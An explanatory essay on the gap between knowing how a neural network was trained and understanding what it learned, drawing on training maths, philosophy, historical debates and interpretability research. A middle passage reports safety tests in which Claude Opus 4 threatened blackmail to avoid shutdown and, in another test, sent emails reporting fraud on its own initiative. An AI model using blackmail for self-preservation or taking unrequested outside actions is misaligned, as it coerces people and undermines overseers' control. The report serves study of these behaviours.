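# Knowing how an AI was trained and knowing what it learned

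## What developers specify and what training produces

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights. Developers train a network by writing a program that adjusts its weights step by step until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. They do not set the weights by hand.

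Because people write the training program and collect the examples, many conclude that people understand the resulting systems. Others, including researchers who build such systems, reply that they know how they trained a network but not what it learned. Which view is right depends on what exactly the developers specify and how much of the finished network a person can trace back to those specifications.

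### How training works

Developers begin with a training procedure. It includes an architecture, which is the fixed layout of the network's arithmetic: which numbers the network multiplies, adds and passes on, before the weights have useful values. It includes the data, the examples from which the network is to learn, and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs on those examples are. Finally there is an optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, together with its settings. The simplest optimiser is gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

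w_new = w − η·∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose a little. The learning rate, η, controls the size of the step. The rule lowers a weight if raising it would raise the loss, and raises the weight if doing so would lower the loss. A computer applies the rule to all the weights at once, recalculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A number called the random seed determines the random starting weights and the other random choices in the run, such as the order of the examples.

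Developers write the update rule used in training, and they can record every weight at every step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a long survey of work on the theory of neural networks, that few fast-moving sciences have such full access to their governing equations.

Older AI programs were built differently. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, searched possible continuations and scored the resulting positions. Its engineers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed its success to a purpose-built search chip, many levels of parallel computing, deeper search along selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function, which did the scoring, is the part most like a neural network, since it also uses many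 stored numbers to turn a situation into a number. But the engineers could have explained what each stored number meant and roughly what changing it would do, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Chess engineers did not set all such numbers by judgement. In *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a member of the team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, recalls a program he wrote in 1988 to fit the evaluation function by least squares, a standard statistical method. The score of a position P was a weighted sum, E(P) = Σ A_i·F_i(P), in which each F_i measured one feature of the position and each A_i set how much that feature counted. A computer could work out good values for the A_i, but people had defined the features. Anyone who looked up the weight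 for passed pawns, for example, knew what it referred to, even if a computer had chosen its value. Both kinds of system may contain numbers that a computer fitted to data, but in a neural network nobody has decided beforehand what each number will stand for.

### A network with two weights

The whole process can be followed in a very small network. The network multiplies an input x by a weight w1 and then by a weight w2, so its output is w1·w2·x. It is trained on pairs of numbers in which the second is twice the first, so it has to learn the function 2x. The loss is the mean squared error, which is L = (w1·w2 − 2)² when the inputs are scaled so that x² averages 1.

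Any two weights whose product is 2 bring this loss to zero: 1 and 2, or 4 and 0.5, or −1 and −2. There are infinitely many such pairs, and the data contain nothing that favours one over another. The starting weights and the update rule settle which pair training reaches. The two rates in the update rule are

∂L/∂w1 = 2(w1·w2 − 2)·w2 and ∂L/∂w2 = 2(w1·w2 − 2)·w1.

Suppose training starts at w1 = 3 and w2 = 0, with η = 0.01. The rate for w1 is zero, so w1 does not change in the first step. The rate for w2 is −12, so w2 rises to 0.12, the product rises from 0 to 0.36, and the loss falls from 4 to about 2.69. Both weights change from the next step on.

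We can find where training ends without computing every step. In a very small step, w1² changes by about 2·w1 times the change in w1, or −4η(w1·w2 − 2)·w1·w2. w2² changes by the same amount, so the difference w1² − w2² stays constant. Such a constant quantity is called a conservation law. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) uses this network as its first example. The law holds for any data set, so it would be the same if the network had to learn 3x or −5x.

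Training that starts at (3, 0) must therefore end where w1² − w2² = 9 and w1·w2 = 2. Substituting 2/w1 for w2 gives w1⁴ − 9w1² − 4 = 0, so w1² is about 9.42 and the weights are about 3.07 and 0.65. If training starts at (1, 1), w1² − w2² is zero, so the two weights stay equal and each ends at the square root of 2.

One can also change the optimiser. Developers often train with a more elaborate rule called Adam, and in a later paper the same three mathematicians, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, analyse a stripped-down version of it that uses only the sign of each rate and ignores its size. For the two-weight network that rule conserves a different quantity, |w1| − |w2|. Simple algebra then gives the endpoints:

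| Update rule | Start (w1, w2) | What stays constant | End (w1, w2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 1) | w1² − w2² = 0 | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | w1² − w2² = 9 | (3.07, 0.65) |
| Gradient descent | (1, −1) | w1² − w2² = 0 | (0, 0), task not learned |
| Simplified Adam | (3, 0) | \|w1\| − \|w2\| = 3 | (3.56, 0.56) |

The start at (1, −1) fails because the two weights shrink together towards zero, where both rates vanish and the rule has nothing left to change. In the other three cases the network ends up doubling its input, with different weights each time. Someone who asks what the 0.65 stands for will get no answer, since only the product has a meaning. (Larger networks can differ in more than their weights, and may solve the same task by different algorithms.)

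The conservation laws are exact only for infinitely small steps. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − 4η²L, so the first step from (3, 0) changes 9 to 8.9856. Under suitable assumptions, Marcotte and colleagues also bound the error for larger networks by a multiple of the square of the step size. These small errors are not the obstacle to doing the same calculation for a language model.

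### From two weights to billions

The hand calculation worked because one conservation law and one curve of solutions meet in a single point. With more weights, there is far more to determine. If a network has enough conservation laws, they describe its training exactly, but otherwise they give only some of the properties that stay the same from the start of training. Marcotte and colleagues reported in 2023 that nobody knew a general formula for which of the possible solutions training favours, even in a very simple network with two layers, no nonlinear parts and more than one hidden neuron. With the simplified Adam rule, their later numerical search found a conservation law for the two-weight network, but none for these larger two-layer networks or for an attention layer, one of the building blocks of language models.

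Actual systems are many orders of magnitude bigger. Simon and colleagues describe systems with hundreds of interacting components, hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. Each weight's next change depends nonlinearly on the current values of many others and on the training examples being processed, so the effects cannot be worked out separately and then added up. Simon and colleagues call a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless". They hope instead for laws about aggregates, much as the physics of gases describes pressure and temperature without tracking single molecules. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since anyone with access can inspect all the ingredients.

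A computer can find the weights by running the training procedure, but at this scale people lack a derivation that is short enough to follow and shows why the procedure produced those weights.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"We know how it works" can mean at least three things when the subject is a trained network.

Knowing how an AI was trained can mean knowing the procedure: the architecture, loss, data, optimiser and settings. A network's developers have all of this in their files, and it is enough to train the network again.

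Knowing how an AI was trained can also mean knowing why the training procedure works, including why small steps that lower the loss arrive at good weights and why the network then does well on examples that were not in its data. Older theory gave clear guarantees for simple models, but neural networks do better on both counts than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they still describe the field's present understanding as primitive.

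It can also mean knowledge of the learned algorithm, the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, described so that a person can follow and test them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover these algorithms from a network's weights and the numbers it computes between input and output. The field has found many recognisable mechanisms in large models, but it remains largely qualitative and relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

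For the two-weight network, all of this fits on a page, and the learned algorithm is "double the input". With larger networks, developers can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines, which were in use before there was a science of thermodynamics, as a precedent for technology preceding theory. An engine builder of that time could not have explained what limits an engine's efficiency, but he could explain what each valve was for. The developers of a large language model lack much of the theory and, for most of the network, also cannot explain what the parts do. A full training history, the record of how one particular network changed during its run, would not be enough either, because it is a very long series of lists of weights, and somebody would still have to work out what the last list does.

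### The inference and its premises

The step from training to understanding, which people usually take without spelling it out, is an argument with two premises:

1. People chose everything that determines a trained AI system.
2. Whoever chooses what determines a thing understands that thing.
3. Therefore people understand trained AI systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The more general of the two premises is that choosing brings understanding, and there are good reasons to believe it. A bridge designer picks a girder's depth by calculating the load it must carry, so when the bridge sags she has some idea where to look. She chooses each part for what it does, so her reasons for choosing the parts also explain the bridge. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about Deep Blue's builders by comparing the machine's parts to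 gears. The builders would have left out a gear if they hadn't known what it did.

Philosophers have defended a stronger claim, called maker's knowledge. Thomas Hobbes argued in the 1650s that people can have a demonstrative science only of what they construct themselves. Geometry qualifies because people draw its figures. Someone who knows that a figure was made by turning a line about one fixed end knows from that alone that it is a circle with equal radii. Political philosophy also qualifies, because people make the commonwealth. People did not make natural bodies, so they have to guess at their causes from their effects. The philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote in 1710 that the true and the made are convertible. He held that God fully knows nature because God made it, and that people fully know mathematics for the same reason. In his later *New Science*, he extended this to history and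 society, which people also make. If the doctrine holds without restriction, a neural network ought to be among the best-understood objects, because it is entirely an artefact and people defined every arithmetic operation in it.

A circle, however, is constructed in one step, and a person can easily follow the reasoning from that step to the equal radii. Vico's maker also puts the elements together himself, whereas the people who train a neural network choose a rule for putting it together and leave the work to a computer. Both activities are called making, but maker's knowledge belongs to the person who puts the elements together. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton, who shared that year's prize in physics for work on neural networks, makes a similar distinction between the program for how the network learns, which people write, and the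 structure of the finished system, which comes from the data without anybody having programmed it. Vico saw a version of this problem in his own favourite case, the world of nations, which he thought people had made, though what they made often ran contrary to their aims.

The gap exists even though code, data and seed together fix the weights (hardware effects aside). Knowing everything that determines a result can be little help in knowing the result. For example, someone can write a short instruction telling a computer to print the second million digits of pi. The instruction determines the output, but to learn the digits she still has to run the program or look them up.

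The physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett developed a measure of this called logical depth. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett explains that an object is deep if it contains evidence of a long computation, so that no shortcut leads to it from a concise description. The formal definition uses a universal computer running random programs. Let P(x) be the probability that it produces the object x and halts, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if P_t(x)/P(x) < 2^−b, meaning that a run that produces x almost always takes more than t steps. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it at once. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because no description is much shorter than the record and a program that contains the record can print it immediately. The second million digits of pi may be deep, though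 nobody has proved it.

Applying this to neural networks takes some care, because a training procedure that contains trillions of tokens is not a short description. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, defines a relative notion that fits better, in which one object is deep relative to another if every near-minimal program for computing the first from the second runs slowly. A plausible conjecture is that trained weights are deep relative to their training data. The large amount of computation used in training supports this only weakly, since a faster method that nobody has found yet would refute it. Bennett also calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation that eventually halts but holds no evidence that the computation ever took place, a term that suits a training procedure before anyone runs it. Bennett (2013), in the slides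 *Computation and Civilization*, calls the general predicament of having information but lacking the computing power to use it "the irony of inscrutability".

Logical depth explains only part of the gap. It concerns the computation needed to get from the training procedure to the weights, and a developer who has finished the training run has already done that computation. She has the weights but still cannot say what algorithm they carry out, because she lacks a description at a useful level. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this with a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs every atom in a differential, but a lecture on quantum fields would not help someone who asks how it works, because the answer lies in how the gears mesh. Likewise, the update rule and the list of weights fully describe the network, but at a level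 too low for most of the questions people have about it.

### How much did people choose?

The claim that people chose everything that determines the system is weaker than it looks, most clearly for the training data. Hinton says that the big chatbots train on all the data their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, and adds that nobody would teach a child to read from those. No one can have read it all. A trillion tokens of English is about 750 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep about 5,700 years, and the largest models train on several trillion tokens or more. Developers do filter, sample and choose sources, but they can choose a collection by a rule such as "public web pages in these languages" without knowing what the pages say. They choose a given paragraph only indirectly, through the rule, as the person with the postcard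 chose the digits of pi.

The architecture and the optimiser are human choices in a fuller sense, since people wrote them down line by line, but developers often don't know why those choices work. The bridge designer understood her choice of girder because she knew what it was for. According to Simon and colleagues, people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in the daily work. The exceptions they list include a mathematical rule for carrying the best learning rate over from small networks to large ones. Adam is more typical. It and other adaptive optimisers consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models, and the survey lists the reason among its open problems. Developers who pick Adam know its exact formula, but they pick it because it did better in trials.

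## Who has made the inference, and who has denied it

The idea that people must understand machines because people built them is much older than neural networks. It began as a claim about originality, that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. This claim leaves open whether that person also understands the machine, and early writers on computers disagreed about that.

### Lovelace and Turing

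In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never finished. In the last of the long notes she added, she warned readers not to overrate the engine. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

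Lovelace's claim is weaker than the inference, though the two sound alike. In her account, people know the operations they give the engine on punched cards, but they need not know the results. She pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has yet worked out, provided somebody knows the series of operations, and she thought much of the engine's value might lie there. Her example was the Moon, whose disturbed motion astronomers described with about 295 coefficients. Their calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of these, and an engine would at least prevent the arithmetic errors. She also didn't expect the engine's workings to be easy to trace, since several sets of effects would often go on at once and influence one another.

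Her sentence is also true of a computer that trains a chatbot, since the computer applies the update rule as ordered. But Lovelace's programmer chose each card for a purpose, and nobody chose the steps of a learned algorithm that way.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replied to what he called Lady Lovelace's objection. He also gave a stronger version of it, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, and noted that Lovelace had not written "only". Turing reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a mistaken assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make, that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

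Up to this point Turing was writing about unexpected results, much as Lovelace had written about the Moon, but he went further when he came to machines that learn. In his imitation game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed answers alone. He guessed that a program able to do well in it might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate some sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a much smaller program, something like a child's mind, and to educate it.

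Turing wrote in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The ignorance comes with the saving in labour, because a teacher who insisted on knowing what each of the billion digits was for would have to do the work of the sixty programmers Turing estimated would be needed to write the program by hand. Elsewhere in the paper, he allowed for engineers who build a working machine by largely experimental methods and then cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates. This description also fits someone who picks an optimiser because it did better in trials.

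Turing also dealt with an objection that resembles the inference. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the rules that change are of a less pretentious kind and hold only for a time, and he drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the architecture and the update rule stay fixed while the weights change. Someone can know the architecture and the update rule without knowing what the network has learned, just as a lawyer can know the Constitution without knowing the tax code that Congress has passed under it.

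### The exchange of 1960

Ten years later the question came up in the journal *Science*, this time about a working machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the view, which he ascribed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote that people often took this view to mean that a man-made machine must always remain open to human correction, and therefore dismissed warnings about automation.

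Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It scored moves by weighted factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped to work out which weighting would have best fitted the games won, then played on with the new one. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such methods deprive the designer of "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

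Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, but he objected that they may not understand it in time. If a machine acts in seconds and its makers need years to work out what it was doing, they will understand it too late to stop it. He imagined the owner of a bottle factory who sets the plant to maximum productivity. The owner knows exactly what instruction he has given, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

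Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions a machine appears to have are, in his view, the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or hold that people are as mechanical as machines.

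Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel's passage is about where a machine's behaviour comes from. It supports the premise that people chose everything that determines the system, though its reference to "subsidiary" intentions leaves room for a great deal that the programmer specified only through a rule. Wiener complained that the programmer cannot follow what the rule leads to. Both can be right, because someone who has put everything into a machine may still be unable to predict what it will do in time to intervene.

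Samuel had a good case about the checkers program. Wiener admitted that its set of factors was fixed, and people had supplied those factors, as they later did for Deep Thought. Wiener's description fits a modern neural network, in which nobody has defined the factors, much better than it fits the checkers program.

Two decades later, Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) commented on an earlier paper in which Wiener had been less worried about machines. In 1952 Wiener had thought that machines had no will or purpose of their own and threatened people only by embodying human stupidities and shortcomings, which is close to what Samuel argued against him in 1960. Samuel described the later Wiener as almost paranoid about automation, called his fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the computer's large contribution to human progress. This is a reasonable verdict on how computers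 had turned out by 1981, but it does not bear on whether designers could follow what learning programs did, because few of the computers that had made that contribution learned anything.

### "It was designed by people"

Scott Pelley made the inference in nearly pure form in October 2023, when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Hinton said that researchers have a very good idea of roughly what an AI system is doing, but that once it gets really complicated, they understand what is going on in it no better than they understand what is going on in a person's brain. Pelley asked what he meant by saying that nobody knows exactly how it works, and added, "It was designed by people."

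Hinton answered, "No, it wasn't. What we did was we designed the learning algorithm." He likened this to designing the principle of evolution. He said people do not really understand exactly how the resulting networks do what they do.

Pelley stated only one of the argument's two premises, that people designed the system, which is how people usually make the argument. Hinton denied that premise but did not challenge the unstated one, that people understand what they design. He could have challenged it too, because people designed the learning algorithm and developers still do not fully understand it.

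Pelley may have been asking on behalf of his viewers rather than expressing his own opinion. The broadcast had already given him an answer. In a passage about robots that play football, he told viewers that nobody had programmed the robots to play; they "were told to score" and had to learn the rest. He then gave a short and roughly correct account of training. Knowing this evidently did not make the question feel settled, and the account may even have encouraged it, since a process that can be explained in four sentences does not sound like it would produce something nobody understands.

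The interview annoyed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton about neural networks for some thirty years. His *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* goes through the transcript line by line, adding objections. He complained that Pelley asked soft questions and didn't press Hinton on his facts. For example, Pelley did not bring up Hinton's 2016 remark that it was obvious people should stop training radiologists, although by Marcus's count machines had replaced none of them seven years later. Pelley also marvelled at a story that Google's chatbot Bard had written from the words "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." without mentioning that these six words are a famous very short story, which some people attribute to Hemingway. Marcus rejected Hinton's claims that the systems understand, are intelligent, and have experiences as people do.

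However, Marcus wrote "Agreed" on who designed what, and he fully agreed that the resulting networks are not understood. He added that this makes the systems hard to debug and predict, unlike a calculator or a spreadsheet, and so hard to build reliable products with. People who call AI mysterious are often suspected of doing so because it impresses them. Marcus's agreement is useful evidence because he thought the systems were unreliable mimics and still held that nobody knew how they worked.

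In April 2023, six months before the Hinton interview, the same programme made an error in the other direction. It reported that a Google AI program had picked up Bengali without having been trained to know the language. Critics, including Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier helped to lead Google's research group on AI ethics, pointed out that the training data for Google's language model PaLM included Bengali. Knowledge of the training procedure was useful here because a model that can use some Bengali after reading Bengali text is far less surprising than one that can do so without having seen the language. A list of the training languages does not explain how the model connects a Bengali sentence with its English translation, but it was enough for the critics, who were claiming only that the model had seen Bengali.

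### A claim that researchers had solved the problem

Also in 2023, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often describe AI models as black boxes whose reasoning nobody can see, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The claim appeared in a letter to President Biden and in written evidence to the UK Parliament. The firm was defending open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and it said that these advances, which it did not name, ensured the models' integrity.

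The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter to Biden, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. *If Anyone Builds It* names LeCun, Carmack and Cowen and says the firm also recruited a dozen others. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to the US Senate at a bipartisan forum.

People who work on the problem rejected the statement at once. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called it false and said almost any machine learning researcher should have known that. He did not accept that it was a reasonable misreading of the research. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was not true. Carmack said that he had not proofread what he signed, that the statement was "clearly incorrect", and that he did not care much about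 the issue. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have gone back to either government to correct the record. The book was written by committed opponents of the firm's position on AI regulation, so its account should be read as coming from a party to the dispute, but the admissions by Casado and Carmack are hard to dismiss.

The firm argued that people had failed to understand AI and that research had since corrected this. With the first point, it conceded what Hinton had said to Pelley. It did not argue that people understand AI because people built it, although the episode is easy to mistake for an example of that inference. Its claim was about the state of a research field, and one can check it against what the field had achieved.

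Later results show that the matter was far from resolved. Interpretability researchers look for "features", patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something a person can name. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei reported that his company, Anthropic, had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case researchers had found about three per cent of Sonnet's at most. Researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, though Amodei expected a model to contain millions. A circuit is a chain of features that carries out a step of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin.

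A demonstration from December 2024 illustrates the progress made. Many language models at the time answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had gathered statistics on which kinds of text most activated each part of a small model, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, they found strong activity in parts associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, applauded but remarked that finding a similar fault in a five-line program would have been trivial. The researchers had gained real knowledge of a learned mechanism, after months of work on a single wrong answer.

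### Do we know how language models work?

Amodei's essay started the next round of the debate. Amodei, who heads the company that makes Claude, wrote that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". Wiener had encountered much the same expectation, that makers understand what they make, in 1960, though neither man counted how many people held it. Amodei explained that a video game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it to, whereas nobody can say at a precise level why a language model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. He borrowed his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

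In a footnote, Amodei compares developers, who set the training procedure only in broad terms, to a gardener who picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis. The gardener can tell roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape.

Amodei also called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which overstated the case. Steam engines are one precedent and aspirin is another. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the mechanism in 1971. Amodei's own footnote lists other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), both made by people. However, chemists did know the structure of aspirin. They did not understand the body, which nobody had made. With a language model,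 people cannot explain the product itself, and it is harder to find a precedent for that.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and media researcher, replied in June 2025 with *The Black Box Myth*. "We know how LLMs work," he wrote. He said that large language models associate words in a vast vector space, and that people can trace which words are likely to go together. (A vector space represents each word by a long list of numbers, so that related words have similar lists.) He accused the industry of cultivating mystery, and argued that a company that cannot control its product has a shoddy product, unless it can persuade people to feel awe instead.

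Yet Salvaggio conceded most of what Amodei had claimed. He called Amodei's statement accurate in its context and described a trained model as an impenetrable cluster of numbers. He also accepted that how training arrives at particular correlations remains opaque, and that engineers have no precise control over the connections. But he declined to call this not knowing how the system works. Much of the dispute is therefore about the phrase "how it works", which Salvaggio uses for the general principle of the system and Amodei uses for the mechanism behind a particular output.

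They disagree about more than the phrase when Salvaggio uses the general principle to explain what a model did. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model produced a blackmail threat in 84% of runs. Press reports treated this as a glimpse into a mysterious mind. Salvaggio answered that the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and that it continued the story it was given. In another test, the researchers told Claude to act boldly in the service of values such as integrity, and it wrote emails to report fraud at an imaginary drug company. Salvaggio wrote that the model had again produced text to suit the prompt, and that "we know how that part works".

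Salvaggio was right that the testers' choices shaped both results and that reporters should have said more about them. But if the general principle fits both a model that blackmails and one that exposes fraud, it explains neither in much detail. He wrote that the model "inevitably" produced blackmail, although it did not in 16% of the runs with the same prompt. His account does not explain why the figure was 84% and not 20%, or which change to the emails would have lowered it. Finding out would require running more tests or looking inside the model. His statement that what appears most often in the data happens most often in the text is a helpful rule of thumb, but it does not predict which of many patterns in the data a given prompt will elicit.

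By September 2026, people in the AI industry routinely said in public that they did not fully understand their models. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to work out what its own models are doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told them that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours in AI than in ordinary software and are "sort of growing it". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, wrote that such audits were getting really hard and might need new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

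VandeHei and Allen also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the eve of a new model's release: "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Not understanding a technology's consequences is different from not understanding how it works, because the consequences depend on what people do with it. Nobody fully understood the consequences of the printing press, even though any printer could explain how it worked. People on both sides of the argument tend to quote such remarks as if they were all about the inside of the network.

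Self-interest is a poor explanation for this agreement about the mechanism, because the people who agree have such different interests. Salvaggio's suspicion has some basis, since a company may gain from an air of mystery, and safety researchers need people to think their work is unfinished. Amodei wanted more funding for interpretability and hoped to turn it to commercial advantage. But Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the same admission in 2024, when he said it is quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". So did Marcus, who thinks the technology is oversold, and Salvaggio himself, in different words. Andreessen Horowitz had a commercial interest in the opposite claim, and two of the people who had signed or repeated that claim later gave it up.

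### Answering for a system

Salvaggio had another reason to resist talk of black boxes, which holds whoever is right about the phrase "how it works". If nobody understands a system, its makers may try to escape blame for what it does. He argued that much of what the public needs to know has nothing to do with the inside of a neural network. Companies could publish their training data, their criteria for judging it, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. They could also disclose how they alter a user's text before the model receives it and the model's text before the user sees it. People made these decisions, and outsiders do not know them because the companies have chosen not to disclose them.

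Salvaggio's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the universe. According to Salvaggio, xAI released a standard language model whose distinctive manner came from a line in its system prompt, which told it to offer "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to offend.) Anyone who had read that line would have known where the manner came from without knowing anything about the weights.

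The computer scientist Joshua Kroll had made a similar case in 2018, in "The fallacy of inscrutability". People build software for a purpose and make choices and assumptions along the way, Kroll argued, so its designers and operators can always understand it at that higher level. If an organisation uses a system that is inadequate for the job and the results are bad, it should not be able to plead that the system is inscrutable. Kroll's word for such conduct was malpractice. When he calls algorithms fundamentally understandable he comes close to the inference, but his conclusion about responsibility does not need it. The argument can run as follows:

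1. Developers and operators choose a system's data, its goals, its safeguards and the uses to which they put it.
2. They can record these choices, disclose them and measure what the system does to people.
3. Whoever makes such choices on other people's behalf should answer for them.
4. Therefore developers and operators should answer for their systems.

None of the premises requires anybody to understand the learned algorithm. Developers often cannot foresee what a model will do, but they know this and choose to release it anyway. That is a reply to the objection that people are to blame only for what they could have foreseen. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could not have told his creditors that the machinery was to blame. Drug companies have to run trials and report side effects whether or not anyone knows how the drug works, and not knowing is a reason to run more trials.

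Samuel's old position makes better sense as a claim about responsibility than about knowledge. If the only intentions in a machine are its programmer's, the programmer has to answer for them, even if he could have predicted little of the machine's play. One can also accept everything Hinton told Pelley and still hold that people should answer for what they train.

For some purposes, though, disclosing the design choices is not enough. Salvaggio recalls that the activists who first campaigned against black boxes wanted to know what banks were using to automate loan decisions. A bank could meet that demand by publishing its data and criteria, and outsiders could then test whether it treated some groups of applicants worse than others. But Amodei points out that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps some models out of use altogether. A rejected applicant wants to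 know what in her application led to the refusal. She cannot learn this from the training data, and if the lender cannot learn it from the model either, it has to use a simpler model.

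## From "trained to predict the next word" to "only predicts the next word"

Some people argue that because developers trained a language model to predict the next word, predicting words is all it does, so it must be simple and there is little in it to understand. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), the blogger Boris the Brave complains of hearing that language models are next-token predictors and therefore cannot do some task, aren't really thinking, or are just guessing.

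The claim that language models are trained to predict the next word is largely true. Their training begins with next-token prediction, which made up most of the training for the models of 2023. Whether this tells us anything about the finished network depends on what this stage of training determines.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the next-token loss is

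L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over every position in the text. With natural logarithms, a position where the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

The loss determines which outputs score well. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text the next token is "tin" in 70% of cases and "aluminum" in the other 30%. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is high whenever the next token is "aluminum". With any number of possible tokens, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies.

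The loss depends only on the probabilities a network outputs, so two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, however they compute them. After "17 + 34 =", for example, a network could find 51 in a stored list of sums, or it could add the digits and carry. Training could end at different weights in the two-weight network, but the algorithm was always "double the input", whereas in a language model the algorithm can differ too.

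But a network can't store a list of every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, far more than the number of weights in any network. A network that predicts new text well must use a more compact method than a list, but there are many such methods, and the loss doesn't determine which one the network uses.

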